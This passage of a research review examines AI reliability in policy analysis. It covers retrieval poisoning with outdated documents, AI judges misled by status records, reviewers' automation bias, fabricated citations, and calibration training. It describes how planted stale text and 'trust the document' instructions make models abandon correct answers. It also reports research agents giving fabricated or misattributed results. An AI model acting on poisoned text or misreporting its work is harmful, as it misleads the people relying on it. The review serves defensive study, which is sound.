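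The separate status output is the weak point, because a model given the record might copy "enacted, not in force" into it while still writing "requires" in the sentence. A second model given only the draft is less likely to make that mistake. For the most important sentences, the program can write the status from the record and leave the model to explain what the law does.

### When the search returns an outdated document

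Searching before answering gives a model newer information, but the search may also return a document that no longer applies. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, including 100 about law and 70 about the policies of online platforms. One of the legal questions concerned the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to stop deferring to federal agencies' readings of the law. For each model, the researchers took the questions it could answer correctly from memory, added one line giving the old answer and its year, and counted how often the model then got the question wrong.

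On medical questions, the outdated line led a small Llama model to abandon 30% of its correct answers and a small Qwen model to abandon 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. A similar instruction, under a heading that called the old text "most current", led four models to abandon 20 to 62% of their correct legal answers and 41 to 54% of their correct answers on platform policy. The models were partly following instructions in these cases, so the lower medical figures are a better guide to an ordinary search. But a developer could cause the same problem by telling a model to trust its documents in the hope of preventing invented answers. GPT-5.5, a newer model, also abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing an outdated document.

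When given up-to-date documents, models corrected 97 to 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong from memory. But they were poor at judging whether a document still applied.

To study that judgment, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 old rules with known end dates. They showed a model the same text twice, once with a question date before the rule ended and once with a date after. A model that understood the difference would give the old answer only the first time:

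gap = share of old answers while the rule was valid − share after it ended

A perfect score is 1. A model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The low scores in the first column are less bad than they look, because a document's date and today's date don't show when a rule ended, so the model had to remember the change from training. When given the end date, the two large models used it almost perfectly. A "replaced on" field is therefore much more useful than a publication date.

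Asking a model whether a document is out of date is an unreliable check. In one test, Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Models sometimes followed a document even after marking it as superseded or uncertain, so a separate status label is useful only if a program or a person acts on it.

Ahmed and colleagues also tried sorting search results by date as well as relevance. This reduced the share of spoiled answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could make the search favour the outdated document. For legislation, the search should sort by status first. Even accurate dates could mislead, because a bill introduced yesterday is newer than the statute it would amend.

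### When the record has a gap

A status record is reliable only if it is maintained. Shah and colleagues found that an altered record of technical standards misled models that were checking citations. They designed their test to show what an AI judge, a model that reviews another model's answer, actually checks. For each of 48 replaced standards, the judge saw one wrong answer and three correct ones.

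| Item | Document cited in the answer | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old standard, after its replacement | Object |
| Control | The new standard, on the same date | Accept |
| Date control | The old standard, before its replacement | Accept |
| Decoy | Another old standard, which a newer one updates but doesn't replace | Accept |

A judge fails the decoy if it objects to an answer just because a newer related document exists. In policy, a decoy would be an answer that cites SB 53 while a bill to amend it is pending, since the pending bill hasn't changed the law. The researchers credited a judge with catching a fault only if its stated reason was that the cited document had been replaced.

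The table shows the 24 faults whose replacement was missing from the record. All the judges also saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards.

| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
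| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught fewer faults when the record contained "No replacement recorded" than when there was no record, even though the statement was true. The "Replaced on" field in the SB 315 record above has the same weakness. A warning that the record might have gaps restored most of the catches for three of the judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of the 48 decoys with the plain record, but to 8 with the warning and 8 with no record.

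If the record is complete, a simple program that looks up each citation would do at least as well as the judges, so it makes more sense to run that program on the record and give the judge only the texts. In this test, the program would catch the 24 faults whose replacements were still listed, and GPT-5.5 would catch 23 of the other 24. Someone would then have to sort out the judge's false alarms. The reply form should also let the judge report that the record and the texts disagree. When Shah and colleagues added that option, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults, but the other judges rarely or never used it.

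The test may be easier than policy work, because in 33 of the 48 pairs the old and new standards had almost the same title. Where the titles differed, Claude caught 7 of 15 faults from the texts alone and Gemma caught 2. It could be just as hard to spot that one statute has replaced another under a new name.

### Open web search and curated evidence

A system can search a collection that people have checked instead of the open web. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 6,137 claims rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Fifteen models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked information. The study scored them using macro F1. For each rating, this measure combines how many of the claims with that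 rating the model finds and how often the model is right when it gives that rating. It then averages the six results, and a perfect score is 1.

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that standard models answering from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3 at fact-checking, and that reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version, but Google's models did worse with search and rarely cited any page. Giving models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90.

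The comparison favors the curated evidence because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time, so the models mostly had to find the matching claim and copy its rating. GPT-4o's web search achieved about four fifths of the same gain, which is a good result given that advantage.

A status record also contains the answer, which is its purpose in policy work, but someone has to write and update it. PolitiFact had already published its articles on most of the claims before the test, and DeVerna and colleagues didn't examine breaking news. A bill signed this morning won't be in the collection either.

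Legal research tools also search curated collections, and their vendors once made big promises about them. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters with over 200 questions. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers 17 to 33% of the time. One answer applied the abortion standard from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

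Those products have changed since, and newer tests don't show by how much. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that AI products beat a group of lawyers, but neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. According to Vals AI's *VLAIR*, the comparison tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions about American law.

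Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems they could inspect on Luxembourg's civil law and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The best system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made at least one unsupported or contradicted claim in 8% of its civil law answers and 20% of its GDPR answers. With a search that matched meaning instead of keywords, GPT-5's GDPR rate rose to 36%, so the choice of search matters as well as the model. The exact rates are doubtful, though, because a narrower count, which should include only contradicted claims, gave the best system a rate of 17% on civil law, higher than the 8% from the broader count.

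Only 3 of the 317 questions in that study depended on a particular time or jurisdiction, so it reveals little about whether models overstate a policy's legal status. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests should check both that a citation is real and that the source supports the claim on the relevant date and in the relevant jurisdiction. Such a test would mark an answer wrong if it quoted a bill correctly but presented it as law.

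### Amendments that look like tampering

All these checks assume that the documents are authentic. In *Safer Policy Compliance with Dynamic Epistemic Fallback*, Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) looked for a defence against altered documents. They weakened passages of the GDPR and of HIPAA, an American law on health privacy, for example by changing a duty to keep records from "shall maintain" to "may optionally maintain". They then asked models whether various companies' conduct complied.

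The defence is a single sentence added to the prompt, in one of three versions. The mildest asks the model to consider whether the policy fits together logically. The strongest tells it to notice unusual wording and, if it finds any, to "rely on what you remember about the topic". A second model read the reasoning in each response to check whether the first had noticed the alteration and whether it had refused to use the altered text. These are the results for weakened duties.

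| Model and law | Noticed: no cue → strongest cue | Refused: no cue → strongest cue |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, GDPR | 89% → 100% | 3% → 83% |
| GPT-5-mini, GDPR | 21% → 98% | 3% → 92% |
| Qwen3-30B, GDPR | 25% → 50% | 8% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1, HIPAA | 0% → 59% | 0% → 60% |
| GPT-5-mini, HIPAA | 0% → 8% | 0% → 6% |
| Qwen3-30B, HIPAA | 0% → 6% | 3% → 11% |

The cues worked well in some cases and barely at all in others. On unaltered text, they increased the false alarm rate by only 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points, but that text was the version the models had learned. Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi assumed that each law has one correct, unchanging version, and they acknowledge that other uses need their own tests.

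A genuine amendment made after a model's cutoff looks just like tampering. Suppose a model was trained on the 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act and then receives the version with the amendments that the governor signed in March 2026. The new version makes some duties lighter, as the researchers' alterations did. With the strongest cue, the model might reject the amended text, which will apply on 1 January 2027, and answer from the 2025 text. The instruction to follow documents over prior knowledge causes the opposite error, leading the model to accept an outdated or forged text.

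The model can still usefully report that the supplied text differs from the version it knows, as long as it doesn't decide from memory which to use. A program can then check the status record for an amendment. If the record lists one, the model should use the new text. If it doesn't, the record may be incomplete, so the program should fetch the official text and compare it word for word with the supplied text.

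## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Most organisations also have a person read an AI-written document before anyone relies on it. How much this helps depends on how the person reads it. People tend to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, which researchers call "automation bias".

### Reading the draft, finding the source and opening it

A reviewer can read a draft and judge whether it sounds right, check whether each cited source exists, or open the source to see whether it supports the claim. The table applies these checks to three false sentences about Illinois's SB 315. The Hartwell Institute is invented.

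| Sentence in the draft | Sounds right? | Source exists? | Source supports it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2026 Hartwell Institute study puts the cost of each audit at $40,000. | Yes | No | There is nothing to open |
| Illinois will require annual audits from January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. | Yes | Yes | No, the firm's alert gives January 2028 |
| SB 315 is awaiting the governor's signature, according to McDermott. | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the alert is older than the signature |

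A reviewer who reads only the draft would probably pass all three. Even a reviewer who carefully checks the source would pass the McDermott sentence, so someone or something also has to confirm that the source is still current. A program with a good status record can do this.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows that reading a draft without checking sources catches few errors, though it tested an AI reviewer instead of a person. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as a number from an out-of-date period or from another company, and could look up only a limited number of lines. It caught none of the 25 errors with no lookups, 8 with one, 12 with three, and all 25 with nine, which was enough to cover every line. A human reviewer would already know some figures, but would also sometimes miss an error with the source open.

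### What partial checking leaves behind

A fabricated specific is an invented citation, number, date, quotation or provision that looks checkable. Suppose a report contains three of them, and its reviewers check half of all the specifics and catch 80% of the false ones they check:

Chance of catching a given fabrication: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4  
Chance of catching all three: 0.4³ = 0.064  
Chance that at least one remains: 1 − 0.064 ≈ 94%

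The same reviewers have a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of finding at least one of the three fabrications. Partial checking becomes much more useful if they check everything else after finding one.

Two reviewers can do much better than one, depending on how they divide the work. The figures below are based on the same 80% catch rate and the assumption that one reviewer's mistakes don't make the other's more likely.

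| Who checks what | Chance that at least one of three fabrications remains |
|---|---|
| One reviewer checks half | 94% |
| Two reviewers check the same half | 89% |
| Two reviewers each check half, chosen at random | 74% |
| Two reviewers check different halves | 49% |
| Two reviewers each check everything | 12% |

The 12% is optimistic, because some errors are hard for every reviewer to catch. Reviewers with little time can also check the statements about what is in force first, instead of choosing at random. A policy briefing might contain 40 specific claims but only six statements of that kind.

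In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, about 75% of those who answered a question on checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). That could include people who check one fact in fifty, so it's hard to know how much people really check.

In a survey of researchers for *GhostCite* (2026), 58 of 75 respondents said they always verify an AI-supplied reference externally, even if it looks perfect. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that the same survey found that 42% paste in citation records without checking them and 77% of peer reviewers don't check references thoroughly.

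### Experiments with planted errors

A catch rate of 80% is realistic for some errors and far too high for others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a suggested figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers prepared the suggestions by hand, modelling the errors on ones that language models had made in earlier work. Each worker saw ten tables. The last seven counted towards their score, and four of those came with a wrong suggestion.

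The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. Half saw three wrong suggestions at the start, while the others saw three right ones. Half could win a £0.75 bonus by finishing in the top 10%.

Participants who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and a statistical model that controlled for age, attitudes and other factors showed no difference. Someone who marked every suggestion wrong would have scored 57%. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect.

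Beck and colleagues found that people with favourable views of AI accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. But the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people might explain the difference. They also measured those views in an earlier survey that fewer than half of the participants had completed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as an example of automation bias. It correctly reports that participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took more effort or when they liked AI, but it leaves out the offsetting drop in mistaken corrections. The experiment also had no group that saw the same suggestions without the AI label, so it can't separate the effect of trust in AI from that of task difficulty.

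The type of error mattered much more than anything the researchers varied at random.

| Error in the suggestion | Participants who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip in the figure, such as two swapped digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A real figure that broke one of the task's rules | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen. Participants could compare digits at a glance, but to catch the last kind of error they had to understand a rule and apply it to the table. In another table, only 21% of participants correctly judged a suggestion that was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity.

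Professionals can also follow bad suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

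Other medical studies had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a simulated diagnosis task with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what people managed without help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a biased answer from a language model often kept their first diagnosis or did worse on a second attempt. The estimate of that effect is extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio between 6 and almost 5,900.

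Policy reviewers can usually open a statute or a bill record, whereas radiologists have to interpret an image and can't look up the answer. The drop in accuracy should therefore be smaller for policy reviewers who check these sources.

Peer review is closer to checking a policy report, because reviewers read a long document and look for faults. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers in controlled trials found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into manuscripts, and training helped little. At a catch rate of one third, a reviewer would miss at least one of three errors 96% of the time, so the 40% in the earlier arithmetic is not especially pessimistic.

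Omissions may be the hardest errors to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. Dropping "if enacted" from a summary is also a deletion, and it leaves no false detail for a reviewer to notice. Litvak didn't test people or count false alarms, so these results don't show that AI reviews better than humans do.

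### False references in published papers

Outside experiments, the best-documented failures involve references. Experts, normally three to five per paper, had reviewed every paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, later ran 4,841 of the 5,290 papers through software that searches the web and academic databases for each reference. Its staff then checked the references that the software couldn't find and identified 100 false ones in 53 papers.

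Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by type. Sixty-six were completely invented, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four had a working identifier or link that led to a different paper. A reviewer who clicked the link and saw a real paper might have stopped there, so even to confirm that a source exists, reviewers have to compare its title and authors with the citation.

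GPTZero and Ansari attribute the references to AI because of how they look, which is reasonable but doesn't always prove that AI wrote them. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", which a researcher is very unlikely to have typed. Another had already appeared in an early version of a different paper. Ansari suggests that a model learned it from there, but a person copying from that paper's reference list would have left the same evidence.

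Ansari concludes that peer review lacks effective checks on citations, and the cases support that. But nobody knows whether the reviewers looked up any of the false references, so the cases don't show that they were unable to spot them.

*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found false references in 20 papers at language technology conferences in 2024 and in 275 in 2025. Matching titles against reference databases was enough to find them, but a reviewer is unlikely to recognise a false reference outside their own field in the time available.

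People still need to confirm software's results. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, checked 464 suspect references by hand and confirmed only 30 as fabricated, using a deliberately strict standard.

### Errors in official documents

Government reports have had similar problems. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes cases from the United States, the European Union and South Africa between May 2025 and April 2026.

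| Document | Errors | Who found what | Did AI cause them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment | Some studies didn't exist, and others were misattributed | The Washington Post found "oaicite" markers in dozens of footnotes | Someone used an OpenAI tool for at least some references |
| Threat reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | By one count, 26 of 492 footnotes in one report were incorrect | Outside researchers found the faulty references | Possibly |
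| South Africa's draft national AI policy | At least 6 of 67 academic citations were fabricated | Journalists reported the fabricated citations | The false citations alone don't prove it |

The White House case has the strongest evidence of AI use, because OpenAI's tools leave the "oaicite" marker in text that people copy from them. The marker doesn't show that AI wrote the assessment itself, and a marked reference isn't necessarily false, since a model can also cite real studies.

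It is less clear whether AI caused the errors in the ENISA case. Tech Policy Press describes the references as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous", so some mistakes may have been human. ENISA later issued a revised version that corrected some links, and people often got links wrong before chatbots existed. South Africa's government withdrew its draft after the press reports.

A small spot check would have had a good chance of exposing two of these documents. A reviewer who looked up 10 of South Africa's 67 citations at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six known fabrications, rising to 89% with 20 citations. A random check of 20 of ENISA's 492 footnotes would have had a 67% chance of including at least one of the 26 incorrect ones. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a bad reference after looking it up. Sampling can't be relied on to find every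 error, but it can show with little effort that a document needs a full check.

### Why caught errors don't give a detection rate

It's tempting to treat these cases as a measure of how well people review AI-assisted work. A detection rate requires two numbers:

detection rate = errors caught / (errors caught + errors missed)

For NeurIPS, we don't know how many faulty references were submitted or how many the reviewers caught. GPTZero later found 100 that they had missed. If reviewers had removed 900 others before publication, and GPTZero had found everything that remained, their detection rate would be 90%. If they had removed none, it would be zero. GPTZero may also have missed some, and its software didn't cover every accepted paper.

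Rising counts are also hard to interpret, because they could mean that more people are using AI carelessly, that more people are looking for false references, or both.

Records of corrections show that reviewers catch some errors, but not how many they miss. For example, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* describes doctors fixing names, drug doses and test details in AI-written notes.

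An organisation can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in drafts and counting how many they find. Bengio and colleagues mention a related idea, "reliance drills", which test whether staff depend too much on AI. For policy work, a drill could include a briefing that describes a bill as law. Including correct drafts would show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

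Comparing two reviewers' lists is a way to estimate how many errors they missed without planting any. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a report, a second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the errors the first one found, which suggests that the second reviewer's 10 are about half of all the errors, for a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so about 4 remain. The real number is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones.

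### Real numbers attached to the wrong source

Research papers written entirely by AI can give auditors a complete record of the work, which most published papers don't. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) used such records in *Beyond fabrication* to study papers from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each attempted 15 open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity.

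The researchers labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. Roughly four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared in the files would have accepted 87 to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

The same thing can easily happen with dates in law. "January 1, 2026" appears in the official text of California's SB 53, but it belongs to another law. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but its audit duty starts on a different date. A reviewer who searched either document for the date would find it and might approve a sentence that uses it wrongly.

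Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a program that also compares the words around a number with the labels on the possible sources. When it certified a claim, human annotators agreed 78 times out of 85. But it certified only 23% of the claims, and people could trace most of the rest. An analyst using such a program should have a person check the uncertified claims rather than treat them as likely errors.

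Other audits also find frequent problems, but their rates depend heavily on how the auditors check. Woo, Lee and Huang (2026), in *YouRA*, cite an earlier benchmark in which coding agents reported fabricated or unverified results in roughly 80% of cases. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 papers with a different AI judge and setup, twice as many passed. In an audit of AI-written medical notes, *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the AI reviewer's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

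Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, collected 282 volunteer reviews of 140 papers that their automated system had written. The reviewers found some of the work strong but also reported integrity problems. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, report difficulties with their own system that included proper citation and detecting fabricated descriptions. They used baseline papers with the authors' permission and had written some of those papers themselves, which put them in an unusually good position to notice mistakes.

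### What makes review more effective

Links to the evidence seem to help reviewers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool that cites relevant passages in court documents to help people check whether a creditor has met the requirements for winning a case that the defendant didn't contest. Participants who used it were more accurate and took 24 to 34% less time than people working alone, although the time saved wasn't statistically significant for two of the requirements. This comparison doesn't measure how often participants caught the tool's mistakes.

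More information from the AI system doesn't always have the same benefit. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In the study of rare blood diseases, showing doctors the model's reasoning didn't undo the effect of a biased answer. Unlike an explanation from the model, a link to a statute gives the reviewer evidence that the model didn't write.

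*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. A policy tool should therefore show the relevant sentence of the law beside each claim, with its date and status. If the tool only links to the first page of a 60-page bill, the reviewer still has to find that sentence.

The evidence is inconsistent, but it suggests that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all had experts doing tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine that did used online workers with no stake in the result. But the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced got over half of the ratings wrong when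 the suggestion was wrong.

Experts can find errors that a general reader would miss. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025), specialists reviewed AI drafts of documents for drug regulators. They noticed that the model had assigned a "no observed adverse effect level" to laboratory studies for which that measure was inappropriate. They also noticed that it had a drug effect starting at 11 hours instead of 7. Without a count of the errors they missed, these examples don't show how reliably experts catch such mistakes.

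Extra time helps if reviewers spend it on the sources. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people who took longer were more accurate after adjusting for other differences, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. Slower participants also rejected more correct suggestions. Organisations that give reviewers extra time should tell them which claims to look up.

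Labels and warnings may do less than their designers hope. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to edit abstracts for a mock conference. When the researchers didn't know the source, they edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones and found them more readable. Telling them the source closed the editing gap, but mainly because they edited the human-written abstracts less. The experiment measured how much people edited, not whether they caught errors. Kelley and colleagues found that people disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes but responded better to advice on checking the results.

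Bengio and colleagues list holding reviewers accountable for mistakes among the measures proposed for older kinds of automation, but the experience of courts is discouraging. Judges have sanctioned people for false citations since late 2022, yet *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports over 1,000 filings that contained them, with the number growing every year. AI use also grew over that period, so sanctions may have prevented many more. The £0.75 bonus in the emissions experiment didn't improve accuracy either, but missing out on it is much less serious than a fine or a referral to the bar.

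Automated checkers can narrow the search for human reviewers. Liu and colleagues tested five models on legal excerpts with planted citation errors, and GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could search. Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of the errors it flagged were real, so a reviewer would have had to dismiss about three false alarms for every two real errors. That would be tedious, but much faster than checking every citation.

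### Is a wrong legal status harder to notice than a fake citation?

No published experiment appears to have directly compared how well reviewers catch fake citations and wrong policy statuses. A wrong status is probably harder to notice, at least for a reviewer who checks references. A search for a fake citation fails, which is a clear warning. But if a draft describes a bill as law, the search finds a real bill, whose wording may read just like a law's.

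In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of slips in the figures but only 31% of the errors they could find only by applying a rule. Deciding whether a duty is in force also means applying a rule, often to dates in different parts of a document, so reviewers may also miss errors about that. But each participant saw only a few tables with errors, so the low score may reflect particular tables more than the type of error. The participants also weren't lawyers. An expert on state AI law might immediately spot a false claim about SB 315 but miss an invented reference to an unfamiliar study.

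Public attention may also lead reviewers to concentrate on fake citations. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students and found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking AI output more often. It also found that models made confident mistakes about amended statutes, with an error rate of up to 31.7%. Students who have learned to check whether a case exists may not think to check whether a statute has changed, but the survey relied on self-reported habits and didn't test this.

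Professional rules could encourage the same narrow focus. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), Texas has proposed requiring people who sign court filings to vouch that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. An accurate quotation from a repealed statute could meet that standard. The State Bar of California's broader proposal would require lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. Both were proposals when the paper appeared in October 2026.

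Researchers could settle the question by giving policy analysts briefings that contain a fake citation, a wrong start date and a bill described as law, along with correct statements of each kind. Some analysts would have only the briefing, and others would also have links to the sources. If analysts with links caught the fake citations but still missed that the bill was not law, organisations would need to add a separate question about legal status to their review forms.

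## Training models to state confidence that matches their accuracy

Reviewers could use their time better if a draft marked the model's least confident claims. A model can attach a percentage or a hedge to a claim, but these help only if they match how often such claims are right. Common training and testing methods do little to encourage this match.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute part of the problem to how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining, even if its guess has only a 5% chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". A developer that wants a high ranking on these tests has a reason to train its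 model to guess.

One remedy is to subtract points for errors. If p is the chance that an answer is right and an error costs c points:

average score for answering = p − (1 − p) × c

The penalty for a wrong answer must be t / (1 − t) to make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its formula gives 3.

| Answer only if more than this sure | Penalty for an error | Average score when 60% sure | Average score when 80% sure |
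|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose a model is tested on when the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, and its evidence is evenly split between 6 and 7 July. Under ordinary scoring, picking one date earns half a point on average, while answering that sources disagree may earn nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, picking a date loses a point on average.

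Kalai and colleagues want each test prompt to include a confidence threshold, since the right amount of caution depends on the penalty for wrong answers. This would also let an auditor check calibration without asking for percentages. If a model is told to answer only when it is more than 90% sure, at least nine in ten of its answers should be right. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, but the proposal is not a company commitment. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 tells the model neither to confirm nor deny events after its training cutoff that it can't verify. This is company guidance, but it covers when to hold back, not how much confidence the word "likely" should convey.

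Wrong answers can come from pretraining as well as from scoring. Kalai and colleagues show that a model fresh from pretraining tends to get arbitrary facts wrong if its training text rarely mentions them. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The effective date of a minor state bill is a similar fact. Searching for the date helps, but when the search finds nothing useful, ordinary scoring still favours a guess.

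### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

A threshold only settles whether to answer. To train a model to give an accurate percentage, developers can use the Brier score as a penalty. As before, p is the true chance of being right and q is the stated chance. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average:

expected penalty = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²  
= p − 2pq + q²  
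= p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is the same formula as for forecasts. Only the last term depends on what the model states, so the penalty is smallest when q = p.

Squaring the distance between the stated chance and the outcome keeps training from favouring false certainty. If the penalty were the distance itself, a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%.

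The Brier penalty has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer. It can give an answer that is sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence and pay no penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a right answer:

reward if right = 1 − (1 − q)²  
reward if wrong = −q²

A model that states its true chance p of being right then earns p² on average, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. Damani and colleagues prove that this approach works with the Brier score but not with the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit. Under the logarithmic score, an answer with a 30% chance of being right, given with an honest 30% confidence, would earn about −0.31 on average, less than the zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

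### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A model is missing information in a similar way when an analyst gives it a bill but not the record of its signing.

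The table uses expected calibration error, where 0 is a perfect score. This measure groups answers into ten bands by stated confidence, finds the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six unfamiliar tests | Calibration error on unfamiliar tests |
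|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the model's calibration error matched its error rate on both sets of questions, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time. Adding the Brier term largely fixed this on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

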